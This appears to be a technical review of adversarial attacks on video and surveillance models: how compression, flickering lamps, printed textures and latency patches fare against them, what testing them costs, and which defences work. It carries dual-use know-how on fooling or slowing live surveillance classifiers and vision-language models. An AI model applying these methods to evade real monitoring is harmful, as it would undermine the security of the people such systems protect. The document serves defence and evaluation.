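Surveillance cameras usually compress video with the H.264 or H.265 codec. The encoder cuts each frame into blocks, predicts most blocks from frames it has already encoded, and stores only the difference. It writes this difference as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. If the step size is 10, a pattern of strength 4 rounds to 0 and disappears. Many perturbations within a budget of 8/255 consist largely of faint, fine patterns, which this rounding tends to remove.

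Some attacks survive compression much better than others. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tests perturbations that protect photographs from face recognition. MI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, succeeded on 55.9% of images after the lightest JPEG compression and on 28.7% after heavy compression. The success rate of another attack, which gives each pixel its own perturbation budget, fell only from 93.2% to 92.0%.

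An attacker can also include compression in the optimisation. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks models that control robots, using a patch that covers part of the picture. On three of four task groups, strong JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate to between 0 and 12%. When the attacker optimised the patch with JPEG included, the success rate at one strong setting rose from 2% to 28.7%, still far below the rate without compression.

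The best evidence on whether attacks survive H.264 compression comes from *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), which attacks two detectors of faked videos. An attack designed to survive compression still succeeded on 80% of videos against one detector and 91% against the other after very heavy compression. A simpler black-box attack succeeded on 97% and 87% of uncompressed videos, but much less often after compression. These tests used stored videos, and the attacker only had to change a decision between "real" and "fake", so success rates may be lower against a live classifier that distinguishes between many actions.

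Compression matters less to an attacker who alters the frames after the system has decoded them. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) even argues that image classifiers are easier to fool when the attacker perturbs an already compressed image. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper describes the perturbation budgets as identical, but its default settings give PGD a larger budget on compressed images (about 5/255) than on ordinary ones (2/255), and twice as many steps.

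Resizing can remove fine patterns too. Halving a frame's width and height replaces each group of four pixels with roughly their average, so changes of +8, +8, −8 and −8 cancel out. In *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025), perturbations against a model that describes videos still worked when the system shrank frames from 224 by 224 pixels to 112 by 112, provided that the optimisation included the resizing. The paper also reports that its perturbations survive conversion to another file format, but that test used a lossless codec, which doesn't remove anything.

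Dropping frames can disrupt a perturbation that changes over time, but it can also help the attacker. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, a stored patch made a video question-answering model give answers averaging 371 tokens with 8 input frames and 173 with 16.

A poor network connection can cause classification errors even without an attack. *Lost in Transmission* (2022) streamed videos of human actions over six network links and measured the accuracy of a 3D convolutional classifier. Accuracy was 64.8% on the original videos, about 64% over the three best links and 38% to 44% over the other three. Over one of the poor links, the median length of the videos that arrived was 0.07 seconds with H.265 and 1.38 seconds with H.264. A stored perturbation that relies on a particular order of frames would probably lose much of its effect over such a link, but the classifier would often be wrong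 anyway. An operator who is used to such errors may also be slower to suspect an attack.

### Smoothing and several cameras

Smoothing can help strong attacks and hurt weak ones. The table assumes that a system looks at five clips of an event and that fooling one clip doesn't affect the chance of fooling another. It compares an attack that fools 83.1% of clips, the rate for Pony and colleagues' universal flicker at any alignment, with one that fools 28.2%, the rate for a printed texture described below.

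| Success on one clip | Most of five clips fooled | All five clips fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 96% | 40% |
| 28.2% | 14% | 0.2% |

A majority vote therefore helps the stronger attack. The last column applies to a system that raises an alarm if any of the five clips looks suspicious. In practice, overlapping clips share most of their frames, so an attack that fools one will often fool the next, and the rates in both columns would be closer to the rate for a single clip.

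A similar calculation applies to several cameras that watch the same event, if one correct camera is enough to raise the alarm. If the results are independent, the stronger attack would fool two cameras 69% of the time and three cameras 57% of the time, while the weaker one would fool them 8% and 2% of the time. These figures are estimates, since none of the experiments below tested several cameras on the same event. An attacker who alters the video has to gain access to every stream, whereas a change in the lighting can affect every camera in a room.

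### Optimising through a learned codec

Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues (2023), in *RoVISQ*, built compression into a universal attack on video classifiers. They used learned codecs, in which neural networks estimate the motion between frames, predict the next frame and compress the difference. The developers train these networks together to minimise

$$R(b_t) + \lambda\, D(x_t, y_t)$$

where R is the number of bits in the compressed frame b_t, and D is the difference between the original frame x_t and the decoded frame y_t. A small λ gives strong compression and poorer pictures.

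In a standard codec, engineers design these steps by hand, and many of them are yes-or-no choices or rounding. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves a rounded number the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the pixel. Learned codecs also round, but their developers replace the rounding with a smooth approximation during training to get gradients. An attacker with the codec's parameters can use the same gradients, as *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) points out.

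Some learned codecs are harder to attack than others. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested image codecs as a defence and found that those with realistic reconstructions were much harder to attack, even for an attacker who knew about the defence. The team broke codecs with less realistic output.

The attack in *RoVISQ* tries to increase the number of bits while fooling the classifier. For a clip with the correct label c, the part of the objective that concerns the classifier is

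$$L_{\text{adv}} = F_c(\bar{Y}) - \max_{j\neq c} F_j(\bar{Y})$$

where Ȳ is the attacked clip after decoding and F gives the classifier's score for each label. The attack succeeds when this falls below zero. If the correct label scores 0.3 and the best wrong label 0.5, for example, the value is −0.2. To make the perturbation universal, Chang and colleagues trained it on many videos, four compression levels, three ways of ordering the frames for encoding, and random shifts in time, which deal with the boundary effect.

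With a budget of 10/255, perturbations computed for individual videos fooled the classifiers more than 90% of the time. The universal version fooled them up to 85.4% of the time on UCF-101 and up to 87.5% on Jester. The next table gives Jester results at the strongest and weakest of the four compression levels, for classifiers whose parameters the attacker didn't have.

| Target | Compression | GEO-TRAP | U3D | RoVISQ |
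|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPN | Strongest | 6.4% | 7.4% | 71.3% |
| TPN | Weakest | 32.4% | 36.1% | 82.4% |
| SlowFast | Strongest | 11.2% | 10.2% | 73.2% |
| SlowFast | Weakest | 54.6% | 60.2% | 81.5% |
| I3D | Strongest | 8.3% | 6.5% | 70.4% |
| I3D | Weakest | 42.6% | 48.1% | 83.3% |

The RoVISQ perturbations in the table were generated using I3D as the surrogate for attacks on TPN and SlowFast, and SlowFast as the surrogate for attacks on I3D. U3D fooled I3D on more than 80% of videos in its developers' own tests, but on only 6.5% here under the strongest compression. The datasets differ, but U3D's success rate also rises steadily as compression weakens, so compression clearly reduces it. A high success rate on uncompressed video is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work against a live camera.

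However, the RoVISQ attacker had the advantage of knowing the codec, DVC, and had optimised the perturbation to pass through it, though without knowing the classifier. Chang and colleagues tested H.264 and H.265 only for bit rate and picture quality, not for whether a classifier still gives the wrong label. The universal perturbation increased the bit rate by 65% with H.264 and 78% with H.265, but random noise increased it by 46% and 62%, so most of the increase wasn't specific to the attack. It is still unknown whether RoVISQ can fool a classifier when the video has passed through an ordinary camera's codec.

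The paper's attack works in real time only in the sense that the attacker adds a stored perturbation to the stream. This requires access to the video before the system encodes it. An operator who monitors network traffic may notice the attack, because the tested version deliberately increases the bit rate.

Compressing each frame with JPEG before the codec reduced the universal attack's success rate on UCF-101 from about 81% to between 61% and 72%, depending on the classifier. It also lowered the classifiers' accuracy on clean videos by 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points.

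### Flickering light

An attacker who changes the scene doesn't need access to the stream, and the perturbation reaches the camera before any compression. Pony and colleagues showed this with a coloured lamp in a room where a camera filmed a person performing actions. The camera sent 25 frames per second to a computer running I3D, which labelled the latest 90 frames twice a second.

In one demonstration, the researchers recorded a person ironing and computed a flicker for that action in advance. They then played the flicker in a similar scene, with the person in a different position and different clothes. During the attack, I3D's score for "ironing" fell and its score for "drawing" rose until the label changed. Another demonstration used a universal flicker that required no knowledge of the scene.

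This is the only attack in this section that ran against a live camera and a classifier at the same time. Pony and colleagues published example videos and a plot of the scores but no success rate, so readers can't calculate how far the physical rate falls below the digital one, which was 83.1% at any alignment.

I3D's input covers 3.6 seconds at 25 frames per second, so in the demonstration the label changed only once the clip contained enough altered frames, and the effect lasted for a while after the flicker stopped. To hide a short event, an attacker might have to start the flicker before it begins.

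The group that developed RoVISQ later tested flicker against a learned codec. *NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates of 83% to 86% in digital tests for a universal flicker trained on a different classifier from the one under attack. The colour shifts were much larger than 8/255. When the group used a real lamp, they measured only the codec's performance. Picture quality fell by up to 6.5 decibels and the bit rate rose by up to 1.6 times.

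The lamp test doesn't compare optimised flicker with random flicker, so even that physical effect may have little to do with the optimisation. In the digital tests, random flicker also raised the bit rate by 1.6 times on average and reduced picture quality by 10.5 decibels.

### Printed textures

A printed texture is easier to use than a lamp because it doesn't have to change over time, but its size, angle and visibility in the video change as the object or the camera moves. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an attack called TARA. The researchers recorded how flat surfaces move through real videos and optimised one texture over many of these movements, including moments when a hand partly covers it.

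Averaging over many videos worked less well, because a change that strengthened the attack on one video often weakened it on another. TARA therefore first pushes the model's internal descriptions of all the attacked videos towards each other and away from those of the clean videos. It then adjusts the texture to make the model's final answer wrong. This takes 360 updates for each action model, before the texture goes into use.

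Xia and colleagues tested two tasks on videos that weren't used for the optimisation. In action anticipation, the model predicts what a person in a kitchen will do next, and in action recognition, it identifies what somebody is doing with an object. The targets included V-JEPA 2, a recent model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos.

| Texture | Anticipation, mean of three models | Recognition, mean of three models |
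|---|---|---|
| Plain black | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Random | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Best earlier method | 35.7% | 20.2% |
| TARA | 41.1% | 26.0% |

Results varied widely between models. On the anticipation task, TARA fooled V-JEPA 2.1 on 67.1% of videos but V-JEPA 2 on only 26.1%. When Xia and colleagues optimised the texture at a fixed position instead of accounting for movement, the mean success rate for anticipation fell from 41.1% to 6.6%.

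They then printed the textures and filmed them on real objects. For comparison, they inserted the same textures digitally into real recordings. The next table shows the results for V-JEPA 2. EOT is an older method that averages over changes in the texture's appearance.

| Task | TARA, digital | TARA, printed | EOT, digital | EOT, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | 32.4% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
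| Recognition | 25.8% | 28.2% | 21.2% | 23.1% |

Printing and filming hardly changed the success rates. For recognition, the rates rose by about two percentage points, which is probably chance. The percentages for printed attacks match 9 of 28 videos for anticipation and 11 of 39 for recognition, or multiples of those counts. If the tests were that small, TARA succeeded on one more video than EOT in anticipation and two more in recognition. The digital percentages seem to come from more videos, so the two sets of results may not cover the same recordings.

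TARA was also less effective when the content and movement were unfamiliar. In a separate digital test of anticipation with V-JEPA 2, it succeeded on 40.5% of videos when both came from the training data, and on 28.8% when both were new. Random noise, JPEG compression and changes in brightness made little difference, but strong blur weakened the attack.

These results are the best evidence that a printed texture can fool a modern video model, but the videos show hands and objects at close range. A ceiling surveillance camera sees people from several metres away, so a texture of the same size would cover fewer pixels and lose more detail to blur and compression. Xia and colleagues also had the target model's parameters. Even with these advantages, the printed texture failed on about seven videos in ten.

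### Making the system miss its own deadline

In attacks meant to cause delay, the defender's system does most of the computation while the stream is running, because the attacker prepares the perturbation in advance.

Tang and colleagues use the stored patch from *VidDoS* to slow down models that answer questions about videos. In their main comparison, the largest relative increase was for Video-LLaVA on driving videos. Its average answer grew from 2 tokens to 411, or about 206 times as long, and its response time rose from 0.38 to 11.47 seconds. On general questions, the same model gave longer answers even without the patch, and the patch made them 17.9 times as long.

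The response time of another model, Qwen3-VL, rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds on the driving videos. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 15.5-fold increase, but the figures in their table give a ratio of about 97 and a difference of 15.4 seconds. A surveillance system meant to query this model every second, but which had to wait for each answer before sending the next query, would fall more than 14 seconds further behind with each one.

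The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Qwen3-VL's answers on the same collection of driving videos averaged 173, 395 and 487 tokens in three of the paper's tests. The streaming test was also a simulation based on driving footage. A patch trained on one driving collection transferred well to another, where LLaVA-NeXT-Video's answers averaged 487 tokens, but on general videos they averaged only 63. An attacker would therefore probably need footage similar to the surveillance camera's.

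The operator can limit the delay by capping the length of the answer. The tests allowed up to 512 tokens, far more than a yes-or-no question needs. At Qwen3-VL's speed of about 0.04 seconds per token, a limit of 10 tokens would keep the response to around half a second. The model might then fail to give a usable answer, so the attack could still prevent an alarm, but it would no longer delay later questions.

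Adding faint noise instead of a patch did not lengthen Qwen3-VL's answer, which stayed at 2 tokens, so the attacker has to replace part of the picture. That makes the patch easier to see than a perturbation within the usual limit. The attacker also needs access to both the video stream and the model's parameters.

*TrackFlood*, the attack that fills the frame with phantom boxes, has a much smaller effect. Gu and colleagues used recorded driving videos and measured the time on a Jetson AGX Orin. The table shows how a universal perturbation with a budget of 8/255 affects the tracker ByteTrack.

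| Detector | Boxes per frame | Tracker time | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 → 9.1 | 2.35 → 2.93 ms | 11% |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 → 14.2 | 2.26 → 3.60 ms | 24% |
| RT-DETR | 22.8 → 65.4 | 3.06 → 6.80 ms | 22% |

The tracker's time more than doubled with RT-DETR, but it started at only a few milliseconds. The detector's time didn't change, so the total rose by at most 24%. In a separate test of four trackers at the same budget, three never missed the 33-millisecond deadline. The fourth, BOT-SORT, has a slow step that corrects for camera movement, and it missed some deadlines even under a much weaker perturbation.

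Larger perturbation budgets often caused missed deadlines. With YOLO26, two trackers that had met every deadline at 8/255 missed 69% and 77% of their deadlines at 16/255. At 32/255 with YOLOv10, ByteTrack missed 62% of its deadlines and the other three trackers missed all of theirs, but ByteTrack with YOLO26 still missed none.

Surveillance often has looser deadlines than driving. At 10 frames per second, the system has 100 milliseconds per frame. At the 8/255 budget, the slowest one percent of frames took about 53 milliseconds or more with the worst combination of detector and tracker. A camera with its own computer would therefore have plenty of time to spare, though a machine shared by many cameras might not. These times exclude image preparation. Gu and colleagues also cite a re-evaluation in which several earlier latency attacks lost most of their effect on different hardware.

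A simple defence is to limit how many boxes the detector passes to the tracker. With RT-DETR, a limit of ten boxes reduced the slowdown from 8% to 1%, but the system kept only 42% of the boxes it would normally use. In a crowded scene, the defence could therefore cause the system to miss more people than the attack does.

### The attack classes compared

Attacks that optimise a perturbation for each clip are too slow for a live stream, but they work very well on stored files. In VCR-Bench, Plinskiy and colleagues measured a 93.0% success rate for I-FGSM, a close relative of PGD, against an undefended classifier.

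Query attacks are even slower. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) points out that a service may detect an attacker's queries, and that compression can remove the perturbation. A surveillance system usually shows its scores only to the operator, so an outsider may be unable to query it.

Small generator networks are fast enough, but the evidence comes from trackers, not from classifiers that combine many frames.

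The table separates three levels of evidence. "Live system" means the attack has succeeded against surveillance in normal operation, which none of these attacks has done. "Laboratory" means researchers measured or demonstrated the attack under controlled conditions, often on recorded video. "Inferred from runtimes" means the attack works on stored video, and only its speed indicates whether it could work live.

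| Attack class | Access needed | Computation during use | Strongest evidence | Level of evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising each clip | Stream and model parameters | Seconds per clip | 93.0% success on stored videos | Inferred from runtimes: too slow | The deadline |
| Queries | Stream and model scores | Hundreds of queries or more per video | 96% success in 24.6 s per video against TSM | Inferred from runtimes: too slow | The deadline and access to scores |
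| Generator for each frame | Stream, and model parameters for training | 8 ms per frame | Tracker kept its object in 48% of frames instead of 91% | Inferred from runtimes: fast enough | No comparable result for clip classifiers |
| Stored perturbation, no codec in training | Stream | 4–7 ms per frame to add | U3D: over 80% without a learned codec, 7–60% with one | Laboratory, recorded video | Compression |
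| Stored perturbation, codec in training | Stream before encoding, and the codec's parameters | Adding a stored pattern | Chang and colleagues: 70–83% on unfamiliar classifiers | Laboratory, recorded video | No classifier test with H.264 or H.265 |
| Flickering light | Control of the lighting | None, only playback | Pony and colleagues: label changed in front of a live camera | Laboratory, live camera | Visible flicker and no measured success rate |
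| Printed texture | An object in view, and model parameters for training | None | Xia and colleagues: 28–32% success when printed | Laboratory, filmed objects | Low success rate, distance and blur |
| Forcing long answers | Stream and model parameters | Adding a stored patch | Tang and colleagues: response time up from 0.16 to 15.57 s | Laboratory, recorded and simulated streams | A limit on answer length |
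| Flooding a tracker | Stream and model parameters | Adding a stored pattern | Gu and colleagues: tracker time up from 3.06 to 6.80 ms | Laboratory, recorded video on an embedded computer | Spare time before the deadline |

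## What does the cost mean for those who test and defend video models?

A defender has to run an attack to find out how often a model fails under it. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test videos that the model still labels correctly when attacked. Testers have no frame deadline, but they need results for many videos, usually with several attacks and models.

Plinskiy and colleagues timed attacks on 19 models. Attacking one video on every model takes about 265 seconds in total, so 100 videos take 7.4 hours for each attack method. Their defence results cover seven attack methods, each tested with no defence and with six defences. At the same speed, those 49 combinations would take about 15 days on one A100.

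### Why a test that stops too early makes a model look safe

An altered video that fools the model proves that an attack can succeed, but a tester who finds none can't tell whether none exists within the perturbation budget or the search missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weaker search can only raise the measured figure.

A badly chosen step size is enough to weaken PGD, as Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, found when they attacked a 3D convolutional network with many combinations of step size and number of steps. Only a narrow range of step sizes worked well. The best value grew with the budget:

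$$\hat\alpha \approx 0.2\,(\epsilon+1)$$

The step α and the budget ε are both measured in brightness levels, so a budget of 8 needs a step of about 1.8. With a step of 0.2, 20 iterations could change a pixel value by at most 4 levels, half the budget. Steps that are too large also weaken the attack, because pixel values jump back and forth between the limits of the budget.

The iteration limit can also affect how robust a model appears. In VCR-Bench, TAdaFormer resisted attacks best, with 49.5% of them succeeding. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that it is harder to manipulate because of how it combines information over time. But attacks on it ran for an average of 18.9 iterations out of a maximum of 20. If every failed attack used all 20, the successful ones averaged about 17.7, compared with 7.5 for VideoMAE by the same calculation. Many of the failed attacks on TAdaFormer may have been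 only a few iterations short. These averages mix several attack methods, so they don't prove that the model is weak, but they are a reason to rerun the test with a higher limit.

The benchmark stops black-box attacks after 200 iterations. One of these attacks, GEO-TRAP, uses two queries per iteration in its original form, so the limit would allow about 400 queries. In its original experiments, GEO-TRAP needed more than that on average even to fool SlowFast on Jester, and tens of thousands for targeted attacks on UCF-101. Surviving 400 queries is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist the attack.

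Longer tests quickly become impractical. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested defences with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that tune their own settings. One part of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours on a single video, so the study used only 30. At that speed, 100 videos would take 43 days.

A success rate therefore means little without the step size, the number of iterations and the query limit. Running time shows whether the attack did as much computation as those settings imply. Memory matters because a tester whose GPU can't hold the whole backward pass has to approximate the gradient, and a poor approximation can make a weak defence look strong.

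### Testing only selected frames and pixels

In January 2026, Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *DDSA*, proposed saving time by testing only the images that matter most. Their method runs the model on each image and computes a priority score:

$$Q = a\,R_{\text{class}} + b\,R_{\text{confidence}} + c\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The user sets the weights a, b and c. The first term is the importance of the predicted class. A search-and-rescue team, for example, might rank people highest and vegetation lowest. The second term rises with the model's confidence. The third is high if the prediction barely changes when the program randomly switches off parts of the network. DDSA attacks the image only if Q is above a threshold, and changes only the pixels that contributed most to the prediction.

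This reduced testing time by 80% to 97%. Nearly all of the saving must come from skipping images, because changing fewer pixels doesn't make a pass through the model faster, and finding the important pixels takes extra passes.

Limiting how many pixels an attack can change also weakens the test. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, 20-step PGD succeeded on 88.9% of images when it could change every pixel and on 82.9% when it could change 40% of them. The share of failed attacks rose from 11.1% to 17.1%, so the same model would look as if it could resist about 1.5 times as many attacks.

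Skipping images carries a larger risk, because the score depends on the model's own prediction. If the model mistakes a person for vegetation, the image gets a low priority and DDSA may never test it. The score is also higher for confident predictions, although uncertain ones are often the easiest to change. Attacks that make something harmless look like an emergency could also go untested, since the harmless class has a low priority.

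Hu and colleagues compare methods with a score that deducts 0.3 points for every attack on an unimportant image, so part of DDSA's advantage comes from the score itself. They tested single images with a small image classifier. This kind of selection could miss weaknesses in a video classifier, such as SlowFast's greater vulnerability at every fourth frame, or clips that become vulnerable only at a certain alignment.

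### How adversarial training multiplies the cost

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters θ to resist the resulting perturbation. Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per batch. Training against a k-step attack takes k pairs of passes to find the perturbation and one more pair to update the model, so it needs about k + 1 times as much computation, or 11 times for a ten-step attack. The true factor is slightly lower because the attack steps don't need gradients for the parameters.

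Kinetics-400 has about 240,000 training videos. The earlier estimate for the faster ViViT model was 35 milliseconds per pair of passes. At that speed, going through the videos 30 times would take 2.9 days on one processor, and adding ten attack steps per video each time would raise that to 32 days.

Kinfu and Vidal started with a network already trained on more than 650,000 videos, then trained it further on UCF-101. They report accuracy but no training times. The table shows the share of test videos that each version labelled correctly.

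| Training | No attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Budget 8, strongest step size | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% |
| Budget 8, step of 8 levels | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% |
| Budget chosen by the model's current weaknesses | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% |
| Budget rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% |

Training on the strongest attacks gave the worst results of the four adversarial methods, so a defender shouldn't spend extra computation on perfecting them. Raising the budget gradually defended best against attacks and needs no extra passes. Choosing the budget based on the model's weaknesses requires attacking the whole training set at six budgets at least every ten rounds, which adds roughly 60% to the attack computation.

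Taking fewer steps would save more. A single step of 8 levels can use the whole budget, which suggests that a few steps might be enough, but the experiments don't compare different numbers of steps. YOPO, described earlier, also saves passes, although its results are for images.

Even the best version in the table labels fewer than a third of videos correctly at the usual budget of 8/255, and it loses 31 percentage points of accuracy on clean videos. Kinfu and Vidal reached 59.8% by putting a network that removes perturbations in front of an ordinary classifier. But the attack in that test ignored the cleaning network, so the result is little evidence of how well the defense would work against an attacker who knows about it.

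### Simple transformations and shuffled frames

A defence on a live camera has to keep up with the stream, but the defender has more time than the attacker. An alarm is still useful three seconds after a fall, whereas a perturbation must be ready before the model reads the clip.

Flipping, rotating, blurring or cropping a video takes very little computation. The next table shows robust accuracy in VCR-Bench, averaged over all models. Korhonen and Zhang are attacks designed for models that rate image quality.

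| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen | Zhang (LPIPS version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% | 8.0% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 6.8% |
| Blurring | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% | 4.4% |
| Shuffling frames | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% | 3.6% |
| Flipping | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 2.9% |

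Someone who tested cropping only against the Korhonen attack would conclude that it protects more than half of all videos, but it protects fewer than one in ten against I-FGSM. Rotation did best in all four columns, but the published success rates imply that it lowered accuracy on clean videos from about 74% to 68%.

Plinskiy and colleagues let the attacker adapt to a defence when they could compute or approximate its gradient, and used a non-adaptive attack otherwise. Their defence table doesn't show which kind of attack produced each result or how much time each defence adds.

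Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that classifiers often recognise an action even when its frames are out of order, but that reordering the frames usually stops a perturbation from working. I3D still labelled 69.1% of videos correctly when all the frames in each video were copies of a single frame. The paper's defence shuffles the frames slightly in ten different ways and combines the ten results.

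They report far better results than a later test by Jiang and colleagues. Both groups attacked SlowFast on Kinetics-400 with a budget of 4/255:

| Attack on the shuffled model | Hwang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of the defence | 89.1% | 80.0% |
| Attacker averages over random shuffles | 94.8% | 3.0% |

The two groups used different videos and attack settings, but that hardly explains a gap of more than 90 points. The 94.8% is also suspicious because an attacker who knows about the defence can always ignore it and run the ordinary attack, so knowing more should never make the attack less successful. The adaptive attack in the first test was probably too weak. Shuffling also failed against TT, an attack that combines gradients from differently ordered versions of a video. Against TT, SlowFast labelled only 5.0% of videos correctly, even though the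 attacker didn't know about the defence.

Hwang and colleagues don't report a delay. Shuffling takes almost no time, but the ten passes would take about 174 milliseconds at the faster ViViT's speed if they ran one after another. A system with a stride of 8 has 267 milliseconds, so it could keep up.

### Checking whether the frames agree

Some defences only detect an attack. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves, to predict the current frame from earlier ones. It then runs the model on both the predicted and the real frame, and flags the real one if the outputs differ too much. The check took about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, or 1 to 12 frame intervals at 30 frames per second, and detected more than 95% of attacked frames. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, point out that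 AdvIT doesn't repair the video, so the operator still has to decide what to do after a warning.

An adaptive attack needs much more computation because of the check. The attacker has to fool the model on both the real frame and the predicted ones. AdvIT also adds random noise to the estimated motion, and Xiao and colleagues averaged over 30 samples of this noise at every step. With three earlier frames, each step takes 1 + 30 × 3 = 91 model evaluations instead of one. They report that the detection rate stayed almost the same.

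A different kind of perturbation got past AdvIT without this extra work. Xie and colleagues tested AdvIT on their noise patterns, which change smoothly over time and so don't make the frames inconsistent with each other. They measured the AUC, the chance that the detector gives an attacked video a higher score than a clean one. Guessing would give 50%. AdvIT scored 97% to 99.8% against three earlier attacks but only 54% to 65% against the noise patterns.

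Other detectors take less time or power. *PAT* (2021) reports an average of 0.01 seconds per video on a Titan XP, less than a third of a frame interval. In *RobustEdge* (2023), Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed a detector of about 12 kilobytes for low-power devices. It stops after the first layer if the answer is already clear. They estimate it needs 25 times less energy than earlier detectors, but they tested it on still images of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

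A defender can also check fewer frames. The FPGA defence in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* searches only key frames for an adversarial patch, then uses optical flow to follow the patch through the frames in between. This avoids most of the searching, but a patch that appears just after a key frame could go unnoticed until the next one.

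### Cleaning the video with a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate pictures or video by removing noise step by step. The image defence DiffPure adds enough noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to restore the image, and a defender can do the same with a clip. VideoPure uses a diffusion model trained on video, predicts the noise from the first frame and reuses that prediction for all the others. It also keeps the result of each restoration step and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for seven versions of the clip.

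Jiang and colleagues timed these methods on an RTX 3090. The table gives their accuracy results for the Non-local Network classifier on 101 UCF-101 videos, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any PGD or TT attack they tried, excluding the smaller AutoAttack test.

| Defence | Delay | PGD, defence unknown | PGD, adaptive | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
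| JPEG compression | not reported | 8.9% | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Shuffling | not reported | 84.1% | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| DiffPure, few steps | 3.0 s | 85.1% | 41.6% | 13.9% |
| DiffPure, many steps | 37.8 s | 88.2% | 72.3% | 39.6% |
| VideoPure | 8.5 s | 94.1% | 100% | 55.4% |

A 32-frame clip lasts 1.07 seconds at 30 frames per second. One camera would therefore need eight such cards to run VideoPure on clips that don't overlap, and each alarm would still come at least 8.5 seconds late. If a new clip started every 8 frames, the camera would need 32.

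VideoPure's 100% accuracy under adaptive PGD is implausibly high. With the defence in place, the same classifier labelled only 96% of clean videos correctly, so the attack did worse than leaving the videos unchanged. When Jiang and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 16/255, the ordinary attack reduced accuracy to 73.3%, while the adaptive one left it at 100%. The adaptive attack was clearly following a misleading gradient, which it approximates by treating the cleaning step as if it changed nothing.

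Jiang and colleagues designed the voting partly to trap the attacker's search in this way. That makes a successful perturbation harder to find, but one may still exist. TT reduced accuracy to 55.4% without using any knowledge of the defence. VideoPure still did much better than shuffling in the AutoAttack test, at 73.3% compared with 3.3%, but the test used 30 videos, so each one counts for more than three percentage points.

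### Does the cost protect a live camera?

For now, with the methods and hardware in the published tests, an attacker who optimises every clip or sends hundreds of queries per video can't keep up with a camera. A defence can slow the attacker further, because the defender runs it once per clip but the attacker has to run it at every step of the attack. If VideoPure adds 8.5 seconds to each pass, ten steps take at least 85 seconds. Averaging over 20 samples per step, as some adaptive attacks do, raises that minimum to 28 minutes.

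Faster hardware narrows the gap slowly. The attack-detection program described earlier ran 3.7 times as fast on an RTX 4090 from 2022 as on a GTX 1080 Ti from 2017. At that pace, the 4.2-fold gap for the fastest attack in VCR-Bench would close in about six years and TVA's 18-fold gap in about twelve, counting from cards released in 2020. Defenders may also use faster hardware to run larger models that take longer to attack.

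Better algorithms can have the same effect immediately. Four iterations were enough to defeat ActionFormer, and cutting an attack from 20 iterations to 4 saves as much time as about seven years of hardware progress at that rate. A trained generator needs no gradient steps while the stream runs.

Offline preparation most weakens the argument that computational cost protects video models, because it removes the attacker's deadline. Xie and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to find a perturbation that they could then add to a live stream in real time. Even a defence that makes the search a hundred times slower would delay such an attacker by only about a day.

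The attacker may not have to run the defence. Jiang and colleagues also tested perturbations computed on a different classifier, with a budget of 16/255. The undefended models labelled 32.3% of the altered videos correctly, and VideoPure raised accuracy only to 50.8%.

Some defenses don't depend on how much computing power the attacker has. Xie and colleagues recommend encrypting the connection between camera and server or adding a watermark that reveals when someone has altered the stream. Neither would help against a flickering lamp or a printed texture, which change the scene before the camera records it.
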